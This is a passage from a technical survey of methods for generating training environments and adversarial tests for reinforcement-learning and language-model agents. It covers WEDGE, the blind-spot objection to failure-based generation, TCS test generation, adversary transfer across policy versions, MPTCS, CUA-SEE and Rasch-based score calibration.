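Step 3 matters because a language model can offer a plausible explanation for almost any 30 episodes. WEDGE compares the policy's success rate on the one-third of episodes with the lowest feature values with its success rate on the one-third with the highest. The gap must be at least 10 percentage points and statistically significant. It must also have the same sign, and be at least 5 points, in episodes not used to set the thresholds.

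One feature that passed is the *blind-path ratio*, the share of the shortest route that the agent must cover before the target is visible. If the route to a bowl is 12 metres long and the bowl comes into view after 9 metres, the ratio is 0.75. A high ratio was the largest weakness of Uni-NaVid, a navigation model trained on scans of real buildings, with a gap of 37.3 points. WEDGE can produce more episodes with a high ratio by choosing new starting points or layouts. An agent trained by reinforcement learning in generated homes struggled most with targets visible from only a few places in their room, so for that agent WEDGE moves the object within the room.

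### Training on the diagnosed weakness

Zhang and colleagues compared WEDGE with two other ways of choosing the same amount of training material. One chose at random, and the other chose episodes that the agent had found hard, whatever the reason. They could not change the weights of the third agent in the table, the general-purpose model Gemini-3.8-flash, so they added a worked example to its prompt instead.

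| Success rate (%) | Reinforcement-learning agent | Uni-NaVid | Gemini | Uni-NaVid, real buildings | Gemini, real buildings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adaptation | 82.1 | 51.6 | 41.0 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| Random episodes | 82.3 | 46.6 | 40.7 | 67.1 | 58.0 |
| Hard episodes | 82.4 | 53.1 | 41.8 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| WEDGE, one round | 85.4 | 54.5 | 43.7 | 71.4 | 63.5 |
| WEDGE, two rounds | 85.6 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 73.4 | 64.2 |

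WEDGE came first in every column, including on scans of real buildings that it had not used to build episodes. Some of its leads are small. In generated homes, one round of WEDGE beat hard episodes by 1.9 points for Gemini, or about six of the 300 test episodes. The 3-point lead for the reinforcement-learning agent is better supported, because it comes from 1,550 episodes and is a little over two standard errors.

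Zhang and colleagues also trained Uni-NaVid separately on episodes selected from existing houses and on episodes in newly generated houses. The success rate was 49.2% with the selected episodes and 51.3% with the generated ones, both below the unadapted model's 51.6%. Training on both sets together gave 54.5%, so the newly generated houses were not enough by themselves.

The second diagnosis gives some idea of how weaknesses change with training. After the first round, the reinforcement-learning agent and Uni-NaVid kept the same main weakness, while Gemini's changed from long blind paths to targets in small rooms of large houses. Comparing main weaknesses is coarser than measuring the overlap between two failure sets, because two versions of an agent can share a weakness and still fail in different houses.

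### A filter that suits training better than testing

If the policy solves an episode with probability p, the chance that it succeeds exactly two or three times in five attempts is

10p²(1 − p)³ + 10p³(1 − p)² = 10p²(1 − p)².

This is ten times the square of p(1 − p), the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues use. The filter therefore favours the same episodes but drops episodes with p near 0 or 1 more sharply.

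| Policy's success probability | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the filter keeps the episode | 0% | 2.3% | 25.6% | 62.5% | 25.6% | 2.3% |

Training on the middle of this range makes sense. Uni-NaVid learns by imitating its own successful attempts, so it has nothing to imitate in episodes it never solves and learns little from those it always solves. The reinforcement-learning agent also needs some successes to learn which actions lead to the target.

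The filter's measured benefit is small. WEDGE built 4,215 episodes for the reinforcement-learning agent, and the filter kept 668 (16%). Training on all 4,215 raised the success rate from 82.1% to 84.4%, and training on the 668 raised it to 85.4%. That one-point difference is about 15 test episodes and could be chance. For Uni-NaVid, increasing the share of the hardest episodes from 12.1% to 25.1% lowered the success rate from 49.0% to 47.2%.

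Like learnability, the filter is poorly suited to choosing tests, because it discards episodes that the agent fails in all five attempts, which are the most severe failures. Zhao and colleagues' Q-DEG also excludes such cases, but only because it has no other proof that they are solvable. In WEDGE, the simulator computes a route to the target, and episodes without a valid route have already been rejected. A tester could therefore keep the episodes with no successes, after checking that the target is recognisable from somewhere along the route.

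Zhang and colleagues did not evaluate the episodes as tests, but two of their figures suggest that diagnosis helps find failures. Gemini solved only 64 of the 400 practice episodes that matched its weakness (16%), compared with 41% of ordinary test episodes, though the two sets may also differ in other ways. For the reinforcement-learning agent, WEDGE found a given number of hard target placements in about 21,000 runs, while a search without the diagnosis took about 42,000. Neither figure measures how varied the failures were, and aiming at one feature per round could easily make them less varied.

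### The blind-spot objection

*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues against building environments from a policy's own attempts. The paper studies *terminal agents*, language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each environment consists of an instruction, the files and programs needed for the task, and an automatic check of the result.

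They object that an agent's attempts expose only mistakes in situations that the original environments contain and the agent reaches. They also object that the agent fails less often as it improves, which leaves fewer failures to build new environments from.

Suppose an agent has to repair a database but always gives up when it tries to log in. A generator that bases new tasks on these attempts will produce more tasks about logging in. The attempts don't show that the agent would also delete customer records during the repair, because it never gets that far.

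Fan and colleagues express the difference between a hard task and a model's weakness in terms of probabilities. They describe a solution as a series of situations σ and skills κ, and define the difficulty of a task with goal g as

D = Σ [−log p(σ | g) − log p(κ | σ, g)].

A task is harder if it has more steps, or if it involves more unusual situations or skills. If p comes from a particular model, D is the task's difficulty for that model. If p describes how common the situations and skills are in general, D is a property of the task. The model's weakness is the amount by which D for the model exceeds D for the task in general, counted step by step.

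Suppose people use a certain command in one in eight situations of a given kind, while the model uses it in one in 64. With logarithms to base 2, the skill contributes 3 bits of difficulty in general and 6 bits for this model, so the model's weakness is the difference, 3 bits. Fan and colleagues argue that methods based on failures mostly address such errors in choosing a skill and do not deliberately make tasks longer or introduce unfamiliar situations.

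The formula separates difficulty from weakness, but it does not prove that failure-based methods are limited in this way. A generator can use a failure to write a longer task in a new setting. WEDGE also avoids part of the problem, because it can measure a whole house, including rooms the agent never entered. But it can only find weaknesses that its measurements describe. Those measurements do not include lighting, for example, so WEDGE could not detect that an agent struggles in dark rooms.

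### Making tasks harder without using the policy's failures

Fan and colleagues instead propose making existing tasks harder through a series of edits. In each generation, a language model adds steps to the task or replaces a situation or required skill. The edited task can become the starting point for the next edit only if a reference solution succeeds, doing nothing fails, and a review finds no quality problems. The process runs for 15 generations from each of 500 starting tasks, without using any attempts by the agent that will train on the resulting tasks.

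Three strong models (Hy4 preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) then attempted the tasks eight times each. Pass rates eventually fell to zero when each edit could change a longer stretch of the task, but stayed above zero when each edit could change only one step, partly because later edits could undo earlier ones. A single edit that added steps lowered Claude Opus 5's pass rate by 7.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 for a new situation and 4.0 for a new skill.

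These results are the most useful in the study for a tester, because they show that the method can produce tasks that strong models consistently fail even though a working solution exists. WEDGE's filter removes tests of this kind. Tasks with a pass rate of zero still need inspection, because the reference solution may depend on something the instruction leaves out. The pass rate also doesn't show whether the models fail for one reason or many.

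The policy affects when tasks appear but not what they contain. During training, the agent attempts the current task eight times and moves on to the next only after at least seven successes. Fan and colleagues found that, over the first 50 training steps, the agent partly solved more of the tasks with this schedule than with a random order. This result supports using the current policy to choose the difficulty. The starting tasks also depend on a model's results, since each had to be one that Claude Opus 5 solved in at most four of eight attempts.

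They trained two models for 200 steps and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of command-line tasks. The table shows each model's highest score.

| Training environments | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks made harder by successive edits | 71.5% | 64.9% |
| New tasks built from the agent's failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Failed tasks combined into larger ones | 60.0% | 52.8% |

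The leads over failure-based environments are large, at 8.6 and 9.8 points, but the objection may not explain them. Fan and colleagues built the failure-based method themselves and updated its tasks only every 50 steps, so the agent spent much of its training on tasks aimed at an older version of itself. The two methods also construct tasks differently, since the failure-based one writes new tasks from a collection of weaknesses while the other builds up edits over 15 generations. A direct test of the objection would run the same editing process twice, with access to the agent's failures in only one run. It would also have to record which weaknesses each run missed, which this experiment did not do.

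### Evidence for using the policy's failures

Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who built training applications for computer-using agents at Microsoft Research, say the benefit depends partly on targeting the interactions an agent fails and on improving the environments alongside the model. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) criticises fixed recipes for writing terminal tasks because they take no account of whether the current policy needs a harder, easier or different task.

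*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original environment and its success check in place and changes what surrounds them. For example, if the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the method can hide the mug in a drawer or shorten the description of the room. A language model analyzes the agent's attempts, writes a change that targets a flaw in them, and runs the agent again to check that the task is neither trivial nor impossible.

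In most of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the agent's weights stay fixed and the agent learns through written advice drawn from its attempts. They built 300 software-engineering environments in batches of 50, tailoring each batch to the agent equipped with the advice it had gathered so far. Its success rate on other tasks rose from 47.7% to 54.8% and was still rising at the end. It reached 52.1% with the same number of unmodified environments and 50.4% with environments from a generator that ignored the agent.

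These results show no sign of the agent running out of useful failures over six batches. However, the agent still fails 45% of its tasks, which leaves it plenty to learn from, and the objection concerns agents that rarely fail.

The evidence on blind spots is mixed. In household tasks unlike those used for training, the success rate was 70.4% with advice from the modified environments and 61.4% with advice from the originals. When Huang and colleagues trained a model's weights by reinforcement learning, the modified environments raised success on familiar kinds of task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but success on unfamiliar kinds fell from 89.6% to 88.8%. That drop fits the objection, although it is very small.

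*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It trains a language model to write environments, with a reward based on the agent's regret, but also gives it documents from a large text collection as source material. Ideas for new environments can therefore come from outside the agent's own attempts, and Liu and colleagues found these documents critical to the method's success. On games, the method's lead over training on fixed environments grew with model size. That is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether failures become too rare late in training, because the comparison was between model sizes, not stages of training.

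The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) groups the methods of Fan et al. and Huang et al. together because both keep changing the environments. The source of the changes matters more to a tester because it determines which weaknesses the new environments can reveal.

### Tests aimed at recent mistakes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a test generator in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*. Their method, TCS, uses one language model to write both programs and tests for them. Each test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. During training, the method can check this expected output against a reference solution.

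One example is a programming problem about a football match. Given the score at several moments, the program has to find the largest number of times the match could have been level. For the scores 0–0, 2–2 and 3–3, the answer is 4, because the match could have been level at 0–0, 1–1, 2–2 and 3–3. One incorrect program counts 2–2 twice and outputs 5. A test with these scores and an expected output of 4 is therefore correct and exposes the bug.

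Training has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for any correct test that isn't copied from the problem description. This teaches it to predict outputs, but it earns as much for an easy test that every program passes as for one that exposes a fault. The second stage begins once about 75% of the tests are correct. The model then earns a reward only if its test is correct and a particular faulty program fails it.

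The faulty programs come from a *rolling buffer*, a temporary store that the method fills with the model's own recent work:

- New programs enter the buffer as the model writes them during training.
- In the first stage, any program that runs can enter. The buffer is emptied when the second stage begins, and after that only programs that run but give wrong answers can enter.
- A program leaves once the model has written tests for it, or when it is more than a fixed number of training steps old.

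Suppose the age limit is 20 steps and, at step 300, the model stops counting draws twice. By about step 320, no program with that bug remains in the buffer, so the model no longer earns rewards for exposing it. If the model starts to make a different mistake at step 310, programs with that mistake enter the buffer immediately. The mixture of bugs in the buffer therefore follows that in the model's recent programs, whereas Eniser and colleagues' bug collection favours old bugs.

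### What the ablations show

To measure how useful the tests are, Xu, Zhang and colleagues have the model write 16 programs for a problem and one test for each. They run every program on all 16 tests and select the program that passes the most. The table shows success rates on TACO, a set of programming problems, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| What the model practised | Single program | Program selected with its own tests | Gain from selection |
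| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 5.6% | 5.8% | 0.2 points |
| Writing programs | 11.2% | 11.9% | 0.8 points |
| Writing tests | 7.9% | 15.4% | 7.5 points |
| Both (TCS) | 12.3% | 20.5% | 8.2 points |

Training the model to write tests made selection far more effective, but its tests hardly improved when it was trained to write programs. The gains don't measure test quality alone, because selection also depends on how often at least one of the 16 programs is correct. In a stricter comparison that kept the TCS programs and changed only the tests, tests from the model trained only to write tests gave 18.8%, compared with 20.5% for TCS's own. Training on both tasks together therefore seems to produce somewhat better tests, possibly because better programs contain subtler mistakes for the test writer to find.

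The second stage also helped. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed programs that failed a public test, then used the model's own tests to choose among the rest. These tests added 0.9 points after training with the first-stage reward alone, and 3.1 points after both stages. Starting with the second-stage reward worked badly because the model almost never produced a test that was both correct and revealing, so it had little to learn from.

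They also derive a limit on how often selection can go wrong. Let α be the share of tests with an incorrect expected output, and let δ be the chance that a test is correct and exposes a given faulty program, taking the faulty program that is hardest to expose. If δ is greater than α, the tests are independent and at least one of N programs is correct, the probability of selecting a faulty program with K tests is at most

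(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)²/2).

The first stage reduces α and the second increases δ. With 16 programs and δ − α = 0.5, the limit for 16 tests is about 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. For 64 tests, the limit falls to 0.5%. In practice, going from 16 tests to 64 raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate only from 20.5% to 22.1%. The gain was probably small because many sets of 16 programs contained no correct one, or because the tests rarely exposed some of the faulty ones.

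None of the ablations removes the buffer or changes how long programs stay in it. The nearest comparison is with a model that learned from a fixed collection of tests, each of which exposed a faulty program. With its own tests, that model reached 15.1% on TACO, compared with 20.5% for TCS. But it learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and the programs in its collection came from a larger model, so the difference can't be credited to keeping the programs recent. A fairer comparison would run the second stage twice, once with the rolling buffer and once with a buffer frozen at the start of the stage.

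*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a store with a different rule. It trains separate models to write programs and tests, and its "Mistake Book" keeps every test that the programs fail until the current programs pass it. Without the Mistake Book, the programming model's score on the HumanEval+ benchmark fell from 72.7 to 69.7, while the testing model's combined score for correct and revealing tests barely changed, from 7.14 to 6.99. Like the previous store, the Mistake Book drops a test once the programs pass it, so neither can serve as an archive for detecting forgetting.

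### Does the objection apply to tests?

The main results for WEDGE and for the edited terminal tasks are evidence of better training, since they measure how well an agent performs afterwards. TCS offers evidence about both training and the quality of the tests. Its programs improved only slightly over those of a model that practised only programming, from 11.2% to 12.3%, and the generated tests did not grade them during training. The larger gains came from using the tests to select programs, so they are stronger evidence about the tests than about training.

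Blind spots are a more serious problem in testing than in training. An agent won't improve on a weakness that its training environments omit, but a good test may still reveal it. If the tests omit it too, a developer may release the agent believing it is safe. WEDGE is exposed to this problem because it targets one known weakness at a time. TCS is less exposed because its programming problems come from an outside collection, not from the model's mistakes. Its tests also helped select correct programs written by other, stronger models, so their use was not limited to one model's errors. They may still miss bugs that the training model never produced.

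The shortage of failures also affects testing, but these agents all failed too often to show it. The 7-billion-parameter TCS model still got 76% of its TACO attempts wrong after training, so its buffer was not going to run out. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid failed only once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, collecting the 15 failed episodes that WEDGE needs for a single diagnosis would take about 1.65 million episodes. A tester would have to use failures from earlier checkpoints, or make environments harder without waiting for the final agent to fail.

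## Keeping tests useful when the policy changes

Tests built around one policy's weaknesses start to go out of date as soon as the developer retrains that policy. Building new tests from scratch for every version takes a lot of work. Instead, a tester can adapt the program that searches for failures to each new version, or reuse a set of tests that many different policies fail.

Old tests can help with a new version of a policy only through what the two versions have in common. A theorem in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) covers a robot that could respond to a test in any way, with every way equally likely. For such a robot, two testing methods that draw on the same situations and test actions need the same number of runs on average, even if one concentrates on situations that look dangerous.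 The paper counts a software update as a new robot, so under this assumption the old version's failures would be no guide to the new one's. Real updates change far less than that, so the theorem doesn't rule out reusing old tests.

### Handing an adversary on to the next version

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, train an *adversary*, a second reinforcement learning agent that controls part of the environment and tries to make the tested system fail. In one of their simulators, the system is a car at an intersection and the adversary controls a pedestrian. At every step, the pedestrian accelerates in one of four directions or not at all. The adversary receives a reward for a collision and a small penalty for unlikely movements, so it looks for the most likely way to cause a crash. Unlike the 2018 predictor conditioned on the agent's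 version, which chooses only how an episode starts, this adversary acts throughout the episode.

The adversary learns by deep Q-learning, so its network gives every available action a value in each situation s. When the system changes, the tester trains a new network and combines its values with those of the k adversaries trained on earlier versions:

Q(s) = w₀(s)·Q_new(s) + w₁(s)·Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s)·Q_k(s).

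The weights add up to 1, and a small extra network learns how to set them in each situation. Suppose the only earlier adversary gives stepping forward a value of 0.6 and standing still 0.1, while the new network gives them 0.2 and 0.4. With weights of 0.75 on the earlier adversary and 0.25 on the new network, the combined values are 0.5 and 0.175, so the pedestrian steps forward. Where the car's behaviour has changed, the weights can shift to the new network. This guards against *negative transfer*, in which old knowledge makes learning worse.

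Weighting helps only if an earlier adversary's choice is right for the same situation in the new system. But two systems may share a weakness that appears in different situations, so Corso and Kochenderfer add learned transformations before and after each earlier adversary's network. A *state transformation* alters the description of the situation that the network receives, and an *action value transformation* rearranges the values it outputs.

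For example, suppose an earlier adversary learned to trap an agent by moving right, and the new grid is the old one mirrored across its diagonal. Swapping the two coordinates of each position turns the new grid into the old one. Swapping the values for "right" and "up" then makes the earlier adversary's output work on the new grid. Both transformations are linear and change almost nothing at first, so the method initially behaves like plain weighting.

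### Results on four sequences of systems

Corso and Kochenderfer tested the method on four sequences:

- *Improving grid agent:* an agent tries to reach a reward square without the adversary catching it. They trained it for a million steps and saved ten versions.
- *Different grids:* the walls and rewards change from task to task, and each agent has the best policy for its own grid, assuming an opponent that moves at random.
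- *Improving car:* the car follows fixed driving rules but has a blind spot, which shrinks from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions.
- *Different cars:* nine cars have blind spots of different widths and directions, chosen so that an adversary trained against one does badly against the others.

Each new adversary trained for 3 million steps. The table compares the weighted adversaries with adversaries trained from scratch. Initial performance is an adversary's performance before any training on the new system. The last row gives the number of training steps needed to come close to the best performance reached by training from scratch.

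| | Improving grid agent | Different grids | Improving car | Different cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial performance | Better, but less so for later versions | Better, with the smallest gains of the four | Better, but less so for later versions | Better, and increasingly so with more earlier adversaries |
| Final performance | Better, most of all in the middle of the sequence | Better, most of all with transformations | Better, most of all in the middle of the sequence | Better, most of all with transformations |
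| Training steps | Up to 50% fewer on some versions | More with plain weighting, up to 50% fewer with transformations | Over 90% fewer on some versions | Often fewer with transformations than with plain weighting |

*Fine-tuning* here meant retraining only the last layer of the previous adversary's network. The fine-tuned adversary started well, but in three of the four sequences it ended up performing worse than one trained from scratch. Retraining the whole network might have worked better.

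The improving grid agent is the most relevant case because its ten versions are checkpoints of one training run. Corso and Kochenderfer think the head start shrank because later versions were harder to defeat. They suggest that the final gain was largest for the middle versions because early ones were easy to beat anyway and late ones had few weaknesses left. They call for more experiments to check these explanations.

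The savings don't count the training of the earlier adversaries, which is fair if the developer had to test the earlier versions of the policy anyway. But each earlier adversary in the experiments was trained from scratch, whereas in practice each would combine older networks. Corso and Kochenderfer suggest compressing these combined networks.

The experiment attacked ten checkpoints separately and measured how well the adversaries caused failures, but it does not show whether the checkpoints failed in the same ways. Corso and Kochenderfer leave the comparison of failure types to future work. This comparison matters because an adversary built from old solutions could keep exploiting an old weakness and overlook a new one.

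### Selecting tests that many policies fail

Betten and colleagues reuse tests across policies. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), runs each candidate test on a group of separately trained policies. A test's difficulty score is the share of policies that fail it, except that a test every policy fails scores zero because it may be impossible to pass. With 15 policies, the highest possible score is therefore 14/15, or about 0.93.

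To keep the selected tests varied, an archive stores the test with the highest difficulty score in each cell of a grid, much as MAP-Elites does. Both axes of the grid are calculated from the policies' behaviour on the test. One measures how much the observations differ between the policies' runs, which shows whether they play the situation differently. The other measures how confident the policies are in their choice of action. If three candidates for the same cell defeat 6, 11 and 15 of the 15 policies, they score 0.40, 0.73 and 0, and the archive keeps the second.

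Betten and colleagues drew candidate tests from an evolutionary search and from MDPFuzz, the tool that looks for unfamiliar sequences of states. From each pool they selected one set of tests with MPTCS and another from the failures of a single policy. They ran both sets on 20 other policies. The table shows how many percentage points higher the failure rate was on the MPTCS tests than on the single-policy tests.

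| Source of candidates | Asterix | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary search | 23 | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| MDPFuzz | 5 | 17 | 10 | 6 |

The MDPFuzz figures better show how much a tester would gain by filtering existing tests, because MDPFuzz generated its candidates against one policy, while the evolutionary search already favored candidates that defeated many. In Breakout, the other policies failed only about 40% of the MDPFuzz tests after filtering, up from 24% before.

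Using more policies made the tests harder, but with diminishing returns. The highest possible score rises from 0.5 with two policies to 0.8 with five and 0.95 with 20, while the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of policies. With 15 policies, the evolutionary search would need 3 million runs to test 200 candidates in each of 1,000 generations, but each run can be short because only the first ten steps count.

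Betten and colleagues compared the archive with taking the 2,500 candidates with the highest difficulty scores. The archive's tests led to about 40% more distinct observations per test in Asterix and Seaquest, and 13 times as many in Space Invaders, but slightly fewer in Breakout. In Asterix, the evaluation policies failed 95% of the 2,500 hardest tests, and a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes. Many of those tests may therefore have posed the same problem, which only this policy had learned to solve. Passes on the archive's tests were spread almost evenly across the policies.

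### Can checkpoints replace separately trained policies?

Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies per game, each for 200 million steps. Few developers of a large agent could train that many, but many could save 15 checkpoints from one run. Checkpoints may give very different results from separately trained policies, because they share much of their training.

The clearest evidence comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that checkpoints from one training run make largely similar predictions, while networks trained from different random starting points differ much more. In *Snapshot Ensembles* (2017), the last few checkpoints of an ordinary run were highly correlated, and earlier ones were more diverse but had much higher error rates. Repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate during training produced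 checkpoints that were similarly accurate but less alike.

Reinforcement learning may be less stable. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that a single update typically changes a deep Q-learning agent's preferred action in about 10% of states in Atari games. Neighbouring checkpoints can therefore act differently, although many of these changes may not affect whether the agent fails. Separate runs can also differ greatly. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that, in a small goal-reaching task, runs that differed only in their random seed had similar training statistics but final success rates ranging from about 26% to 67%.

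The difficulty score would also mean something different with checkpoints. Betten and colleagues chose policies of similar strength, but checkpoints get stronger over time. With ten checkpoints, a test that only the first five fail scores 0.5, although the agent has since overcome the problem. A test that only the last five fail gets the same score but is far more urgent, because the agent has lost an ability. Testers would need to compare checkpoints of similar strength or account for their order.

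Separately trained policies are better for finding weaknesses that come from the task or the learning algorithm, since these tend to recur in every run and may well survive the next round of training. But a tester needs an agent's own checkpoints to find what that agent has forgotten. To measure how much the policies' failures overlap, a tester could train five agents, save five late checkpoints of each, and run all 25 policies on the same tests. If two checkpoints of one agent share many more failures than two separate agents do, adding checkpoints to a selection group brings little new information.

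### A benchmark shaped by several agents

The tests in MPTCS can come from any generator, and the group of policies only filters them. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a group of agents to decide what the next tests should be. Computer-use agents are AI models that operate ordinary desktop software by clicking and typing. The method, CUA-SEE, starts from 100 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark and rewrites them over four rounds.

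In each round, several agents attempt the current tasks. CUA-SEE excludes runs that failed for technical reasons and uses the remaining results to sort the tasks into those that are easy for every agent, those on which agents' results differ, and those that are too hard for all of them. A language model then makes suitable tasks harder or adds software features that the benchmark has not covered, while keeping the original task's main requirement. The group's results must support each change, so a one-off error by a single model should not shape the benchmark.

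When a task changes, its automatic check has to change too. CUA-SEE keeps, modifies, removes or adds individual checks, and a second agent that cannot see them builds a correctly finished state that they should accept. This makes impossible tasks less likely, but it is weaker evidence that a task can be done than a successful attempt within the 50-step limit. On 400 attempts by one agent, the checks agreed with human judges 84% of the time.

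Three agents shaped the benchmark and two were held out. The table shows their average scores out of 100.

| | Original tasks | Round 1 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.6 (shaped the tasks) | 89.0 | 64.8 | 53.6 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro (shaped the tasks) | 78.0 | 61.7 | 44.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash (shaped the tasks) | 80.0 | 61.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus (held out) | 73.0 | 59.5 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (held out) | 68.0 | 56.0 | 44.0 |

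The later changes to the tasks seem to have been hard for agents in general. If the new tasks only targeted the three agents' own errors, those agents should have lost more than the other two, but both groups lost about 13 points from round 1 to round 4. Over all four rounds, the three agents did lose more, an average of 33 points against 25. Almost all of that gap appeared in the first round, when the scoring also changed from all-or-nothing to partial credit.

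Of the two held-out agents, Qwen is the cleaner control, because GPT-5.5 also wrote the tasks and their checks. Wang, Tong and colleagues don't report a version shaped by a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much pooling helped.

CUA-SEE also records the software operations its tasks require and deliberately adds new ones. The number of operations rose from 127 to 464. This partly answers the blind-spot objection, since a task can cover a feature that no agent's failure had revealed.

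Pooling has a drawback for an agent's own developer, who wants to know about failures that other agents don't share. CUA-SEE therefore generates a separate series of tasks for each agent. It raises one demand, such as the number of objects to edit, after a clear success and lowers it after a clear failure. This narrows down the level at which that agent starts to fail.

### Why changing tests need a fixed reference

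The five agents' average score fell from 60.6 in round 1 to 47.5 in round 4, although the agents had not changed. A score on changing tests depends on both the agent and the tests. If a new version scores 55 in round 4 and its predecessor scored 62 in round 1, the new version may still be better. To find out, the developer has to run the predecessor on the round 4 tasks too. If the predecessor scores 48 there, the new version is 7 points ahead. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends testing the same agents on both versions whenever a benchmark changes.

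Human judges' standards can change too. On Arena, a site where people compare AI models' answers, the share of outright rejections for the same pairs of models rose by about 21 percentage points a year from a base of 17.1%, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Without comparing unchanged models over time, a provider could mistake rising expectations for a worse product.

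Rerunning only the tests that the old version failed misleads in a different way, because it can make a retrained agent look better than it is. When MDPFuzz generated failing tests against one Breakout policy, other policies of similar strength failed only 24% of them. If a retrained agent differed from its predecessor as much as those policies differed from one another, it would seem to have fixed about three quarters of the bugs without being any better. The old version would show the same apparent advantage on tests generated against the new one.

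A fairer way to compare two versions of a policy is to generate tests against each and run both versions on all the tests. Suppose the new version fails 20% of the tests generated against the old one, and the old version fails 40% of those generated against the new one. If each set of tests fairly represents that version's failures, the shared failures make up 20% of the old version's failure set and 40% of the new version's, so the new version's failure set is half as large. A search that favours certain kinds of failure would distort this estimate.

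Old failures are still useful for checking that a known bug has not come back. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a driving failure, identifies its cause, and generates a family of scenarios with the same cause. Engineers can rerun the family after each update to see whether the problem persists, weakens or disappears. Passing the original scenario alone might only mean that the car now arrives half a second later, so passing the whole family is better evidence that the bug is fixed.

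To compare overall performance, the developer needs a *held-out* set, which is not used in training or in the search for failures. It should represent the conditions that matter and stay the same from version to version. But fixed sets become less useful over time. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can become too easy, or that developers can gradually fit their models to a set by using it repeatedly, even without training on the answers.

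*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) compares checkpoints of a robot policy on a fixed set of scenarios whose random seeds never occurred in training. The same scenarios also helped to choose the final checkpoint, so its score on them is probably somewhat too high, and the paper presents it as the score of a selected checkpoint.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language models are evaluated, suggests combining a stable core of tests with hidden tests that are replaced regularly. The core makes scores comparable over time, and the new tests limit the damage from repeated use. Rotation alone would make scores harder to compare unless the rules for generating tests and the calibration of their difficulty also stayed in place.

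### Changing the tests without changing the scale

If the difficulty of every test is known, different versions can take different tests and still receive comparable scores. School examinations sometimes work this way. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, apply the idea to language models with the *Rasch model*, in which the chance of passing depends only on the model's ability θ and the test's difficulty β:

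P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Suppose an early checkpoint passes half the tests of difficulty −1 and a later one passes half the tests of difficulty +1. Both score 50%, but their abilities are −1 and +1. The later checkpoint would pass about 88% of the earlier one's tests.

A test gives the most information about a policy's ability when the policy's chance p of passing it is one half. In the Rasch model, this information equals p(1 − p), which is Rutherford and colleagues' learnability score. The score is well suited to measuring a policy's overall ability, although it is a poor guide to failures.

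Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025) used a similar model to test checkpoints of six language models during training. They calibrated existing benchmark questions on the results of 102 other models. They then gave each checkpoint questions matched to its estimated ability, easy ones early in training and harder ones later. With ten questions per benchmark, the correlation between a checkpoint's place in training and its score was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for another method of choosing ten questions. The scores also fluctuated much less from one checkpoint to the next.

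All these questions came from a fixed bank. Wang, Yu and Zhang also generate new tests when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing ones. They place each new test on the old scale by running it 40 times on each of nine fixed reference models. Testers of reinforcement learning agents could use stored checkpoints as the reference models, but the same procedure would take 360 runs for each new test.

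The Rasch model also assumes that tests have the same order of difficulty for every policy. Uesato and colleagues' product case makes the same assumption about starting conditions. If retraining replaces one weakness with another, the agent's estimated ability may stay the same even though it now fails entirely different tests. It is therefore still necessary to check which tests each version fails.

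Reweighting avoids this assumption by keeping a concrete quantity fixed, such as the crash rate in ordinary traffic. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) make the surrounding traffic more dangerous in ways tailored to the tested vehicle, then use importance sampling to correct the crash rate. They use three surrogate drivers, one normal, one aggressive and one conservative, to predict where the vehicle might crash. When they used only the conservative driver, the tests missed some crash situations of a less cautious vehicle, and the estimate never reached the true rate. Weighting the three drivers equally solved the problem for all three vehicles they tested.

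They then fitted the weights to each vehicle by concentrating on situations where it behaved differently from the surrogates. For a vehicle trained by reinforcement learning, an equally precise estimate took about 157 million tests in ordinary traffic, 5.7 million with equal weights and 3.7 million with fitted weights. Fitting the weights took another 35,000 tests. Across the three vehicles, fitted weights reduced the number of tests by 22% to 38% compared with equal weights. The vehicles were different designs, not successive versions of one policy, and the simulator divided positions, speeds and actions into discrete steps.

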